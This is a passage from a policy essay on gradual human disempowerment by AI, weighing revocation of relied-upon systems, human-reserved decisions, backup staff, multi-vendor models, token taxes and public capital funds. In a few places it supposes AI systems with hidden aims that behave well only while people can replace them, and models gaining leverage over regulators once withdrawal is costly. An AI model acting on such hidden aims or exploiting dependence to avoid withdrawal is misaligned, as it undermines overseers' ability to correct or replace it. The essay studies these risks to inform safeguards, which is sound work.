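Most riders lost only some time, since they could take a slower route or find a human driver. They may also have been less safe. Waymo's own estimate is that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). But most of those miles were probably on city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and the analysis ended in June 2026.

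The DMV also had unusually clear evidence, because a video of the second incident spread widely online and anyone could see what had gone wrong. If an insurer's model wrongly refused 400 claims a day, a regulator would have no comparable footage to watch.

### The cost of revoking once people depend on a system

If an order like June's withdrew the insurer's model for 12 working days and the insurer had no substitute, about 960,000 claims would arrive during that time. Its 40 employees could settle 24,000 of them, and would need almost two years to clear the rest even if nobody made another claim. The regulator would have the same legal power as before but would be much less willing to use it, so the model would have gained leverage over the regulator as well as the insurer.

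A regulator can make withdrawal less disruptive by removing authority in stages, as California did. For example, a regulator could let an insurer's model go on paying claims but forbid it to refuse any. Rules about how businesses use AI also apply to models that no government can withdraw. If an insurer has downloaded a Chinese model, the Commerce Department can't switch it off, but the state can attach conditions to the licence the insurer needs to sell insurance. This approach works less well for private individuals and for businesses that need no licence.

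Slowing or reversing the shift is easier if people prepare before they depend on AI systems. The proposals below cover different parts of that preparation, and none addresses all five main views about where influence is going.

### Measuring how much AI decides

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of workers and capital. Governments could also require large firms to report which decisions AI makes, how many of those people review and how many they overturn.

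Counting the decisions AI makes would give a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose a bank's AI system settles 99,000 refunds of $20 each while its staff decide 1,000 business loans of $500,000 each. AI makes 99% of the bank's decisions but controls about 0.4% of the money. If AI also chose which 1,000 applicants the staff should consider, it would have a large influence over the loans that neither figure includes. Firms would therefore have to report each kind of decision separately and state whether staff or AI prepared the options.

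The paperwork would cost relatively little. The main weakness is that managers could relabel decisions as recommendations if a high figure brought bad publicity or higher taxes. Christiano's worry about measures that stop reflecting what people care about also applies here.

Measuring the shift would mainly help people notice and correct it, since at present they have little to notice. Measurement would also help if the law ever let AI systems own property. In the earlier example, their share of all wealth grew from 1% to about 4% after ten years, about 18% after twenty and about half after thirty, which would give legislators time to respond if somebody published the figures.

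### Reserving certain decisions for people

A law could require a person to make certain decisions, such as whether to imprison someone, cut off a benefit or order the police to use force. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them. That wording could have let firms avoid the rule easily by having an employee sign whatever the machine proposed. In 2023 the EU's highest court partly closed this loophole by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

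If the law required a person to decide every claim that the insurer refused, people would have to decide 16,000 claims a day, or 20% of the 80,000 it receives. That would take 320 employees, 280 more than the insurer has. At $50,000 each, the additional employees would cost $14 million of the $64 million that the model saves each year. The insurer would still have good reason to use AI, and claimants would regain a human decision in the cases where they most need one.

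However, the employees would have under ten minutes for each claim and might simply agree with the model. Planting mistakes in the model's output could show whether they did. An employee who sees only the model's summary of a case would also find it hard to disagree, so the law would have to guarantee access to the original documents.

A law reserving certain jobs for humans is the most direct answer to the competition view, because a rule that binds every insurer removes the advantage of dropping human control. It also addresses the fear that rulers will no longer need accomplices, provided that the people in those jobs can safely refuse an order. A ruler who ignores court judgments could ignore this law too, but he would have to do so openly.

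### Keeping people able to do the work

Sahoo argues that review procedures fail because they depend on human skills that fade with disuse. He proposes that people deliberate on the most important public decisions even where AI might choose better, accepting the delay in order to keep the skill. In the paper's simulation, the usual safeguards postpone an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, but the finding about doctors who became worse at detecting bowel growths shows that the worry about fading skills is reasonable.

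Some professions practise working without their machines in case the machines fail. Airline pilots still train to fly by hand, and the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. An insurer could have staff settle a random sample of claims without seeing the AI model's answer. This would keep them in practice and show where their decisions differed from the model's.

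Employing 160 more claims handlers for this purpose would cost the insurer $8 million a year, an eighth of its saving. Together with the existing 40, they could settle 10,000 claims a day, only 12.5% of the total. That might be enough to keep settling urgent claims during a withdrawal.

Spare staff who can take over the work of AI systems are a good defence against systems with aims of their own, which have reason to behave well as long as people can replace them. But spare staff look like waste when nothing goes wrong, and a firm under competitive pressure will cut them first unless a regulator requires all competing firms to keep them. Bank regulators do something similar when they require lenders to hold capital against losses that may never come.

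### Using models from several developers

Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy* (2026) calls reliance on a single model a "fatal liability" and urges companies to pay for backups now. A company has to test the backup model on its own work and keep its software compatible with both models, which costs money even if it never switches.

A second supplier mainly helps the insurer bargain, since a supplier has little power over the price if the insurer can move to another model within a week. This addresses the concern, in one version of the owners view, that developers gain the influence. A second supplier also gives some protection against a hidden aim in one model's weights.

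It protects much less against faults that models share, and research on correlated errors suggests they are common. Government action could also affect several suppliers at once, so a company with two models could lose both. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an administration official said any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

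Switching between models also doesn't return any decisions to people. An insurer that can change suppliers in an hour has little reason to fear either supplier, but it may depend on AI as much as before. Its ability to switch could even weaken public control, because if a regulator withdrew one model, another would take over the same decisions.

### Taxing the use of AI

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on AI companies, set as a percentage of what they charge for tokens. If tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the company owes 10 cents. The money would go to the government of the country where the customer is, so a developer couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres. A country such as Greece or Argentina could collect it without having a leading AI company of its own.

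Because developers might under-report how many tokens they sell, Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud company that runs the model responsible for calculating the tax, in up to three stages.

1. The cloud company checks the developer's token count against its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If it can't confirm the count, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil companies.
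3. If that fails as well, outside auditors examine how the model produced its answers.

The paper acknowledges that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so for now the tax would have to rely on the third, which companies are likely to resist to protect their trade secrets. A developer could also hide tokens that its model uses for reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. A company that owns both the model and the cloud service would be checking itself. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own chips has no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest that researchers study an international register of advanced chips to find such firms.

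If the aim is to slow delegation, a more serious problem is that the tax would exempt sales between businesses. It would apply only to final consumers, so that it didn't discourage investment. A person who asks a chatbot for advice would be taxed, but an insurer that replaces its claims handlers with AI would apparently be exempt.

Even without the exemption, a 10% rate would be too low to change many decisions. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, only a tax of $31.50 on a $30 task would make firms account for all the harm that automating it does to their rivals. A 10% token tax would add $3.

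The tax might still raise useful revenue. If developers' sales reach $1 trillion a year, a 10% tax on all of them would raise $100 billion worldwide, about 2% of what the US federal government collects. But revenue could shrink as AI became cheaper, because Irwin and colleagues define their token tax as a percentage of the price. They argue that the tax would stay stable when a developer produced the same tokens with less computation, but it would fall if the developer lowered the price. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling by 47% a quarter, the tax on the same piece of work will fall by 92% in a year. A fixed charge per token would avoid part of this problem, though it would be highest, relative to price, for the cheapest models.

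Token taxes therefore address the problem in the owners view better than the one in the competition view, because they redistribute some of the gains but do little to slow the shift or restore anyone's leverage. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes early, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens. The tax records might be as useful as the revenue, since they would show how much AI each industry used, though not how much authority the AI had.

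### Spreading the ownership of capital

If profits replace wages, governments could make sure everyone owns something that earns profits. They could give people investment accounts, as Davidson suggested, or run a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend.

Alaska has done this with oil revenue, and its fund has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982, typically between $1,000 and $2,000. Although the payments are popular, in 2016 the governor, facing a budget shortfall, vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. It would be harder for politicians to take money from an account in a person's own name than from a fund they control.

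A public fund would need an enormous amount of capital to pay people an income they could live on. To pay each of about 340 million Americans $10,000 a year from a 4% return, it would need $85 trillion, more than the value of all shares listed in the United States at the end of 2025. Faster growth would make this easier, and the government could build up the fund over decades, but by then a few owners might be far ahead in accumulating capital.

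This is the best answer to the owners view. It does little about competition, because a fund seeking high dividends will vote for whichever managers automate most profitably. The law might also have to cap what AI systems can own, as the state bans on legal personhood now do in effect. As Millidge argued, shares protect their owners only while somebody enforces the law, so the reserved jobs in courts and police forces would matter here too.

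### Whether restraint means falling behind

Most of these checks cost money, and a firm that adopted them alone could lose customers. A country can address this by requiring competing firms to follow the same rule. German law, for example, requires most shops to close on Sundays, so a shop that closes doesn't lose business to a rival across the street. But people can still order online, and an AI rule would similarly be less effective if customers could easily buy from a firm it didn't cover.

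If a rule covers every insurer that sells to a country's residents, foreign insurers have to follow it too and gain no advantage there from laxer rules in their own countries. A token tax collected where the customer lives works the same way. Neither measure helps the country's exporters, who would still compete abroad with firms that don't have these costs. A small country with many exporters therefore has more to lose from acting alone than a large one with a big home market.

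A country with a lead of several months in AI can briefly pause development on its own, but a permanent limit would need an agreement, or at least a belief that rivals would accept something similar. Shortly after OpenAI agreed, under government pressure, to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to vetted organisations, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on advanced models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. But DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best models, according to Gordon, and the June withdrawal lasted less than three weeks.

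The record on such agreements is mixed. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax for multinational companies, which many people had thought impossible because each country could attract business by setting lower taxes than the rest. Four years later, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the tax's main rules after pressure from Washington. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States similarly threatened European countries with tariffs when they taxed digital services, many of which American companies provide. They suggest that countries acting together would be harder to intimidate, and point out that the EU passed its AI Act despite American opposition.

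One large market can sometimes change a company's behaviour elsewhere. California's order covered only the state's freeways, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It had its own reason to, since a crash in Texas would have damaged it everywhere. An insurer that had to use human staff in one state would have no comparable reason to use them in others.

Countries can agree on a rule more easily if outsiders can check that everyone is following it. Inspectors might count chips or audit large data centres, but they would struggle to find out whether another country's officials read an AI system's recommendations before signing them. Countries may therefore find it easier to agree on limits to building AI than on limits to relying on it, even though gradual disempowerment is mostly about reliance.

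### Public opinion and political will

American voters are uneasy about AI. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

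These answers show that a restrictive law could be popular, but not what people would give up for one. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still choose the cheaper insurance. More than half of employees use AI at work at least occasionally, and some of them would object if a law took it away.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It is aimed at superintelligence rather than the gradual accumulation of influence, and it has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a critical article in Reason (2026), reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed warning traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. A pause would give institutions time to adapt, but an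 insurer could keep delegating to any existing model that remained legal. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He is therefore unlikely to sign laws that reserve decisions for people or tax AI heavily. But his administration had already withdrawn two leading models with a single letter, so it is willing to control AI companies when it sees a threat to national security.

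That kind of control is hard for voters to use. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's framework for reviewing new models is voluntary in name only, and reports that the administration finished it in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework also leaves out models that anyone can download. If officials can decide privately which models to allow, they gain influence over the developers, which fits the view that AI concentrates power in a few people. A public standard, like California's requirement that Waymo prove it has fixed its cars, would let voters and courts judge whether the officials were using their power well.

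States may be a more likely source of such standards while the president opposes them, since many states already regulate AI. Some of the checks would probably be easier for them to keep than others. A rule that people must decide refused claims would create 280 jobs at one insurer. Those employees would have a reason to defend the rule, and so would anyone who had had a claim refused. Hardly anyone would campaign to keep a requirement to measure how much AI decides, although regulators would need those figures to know whether the other rules were working.
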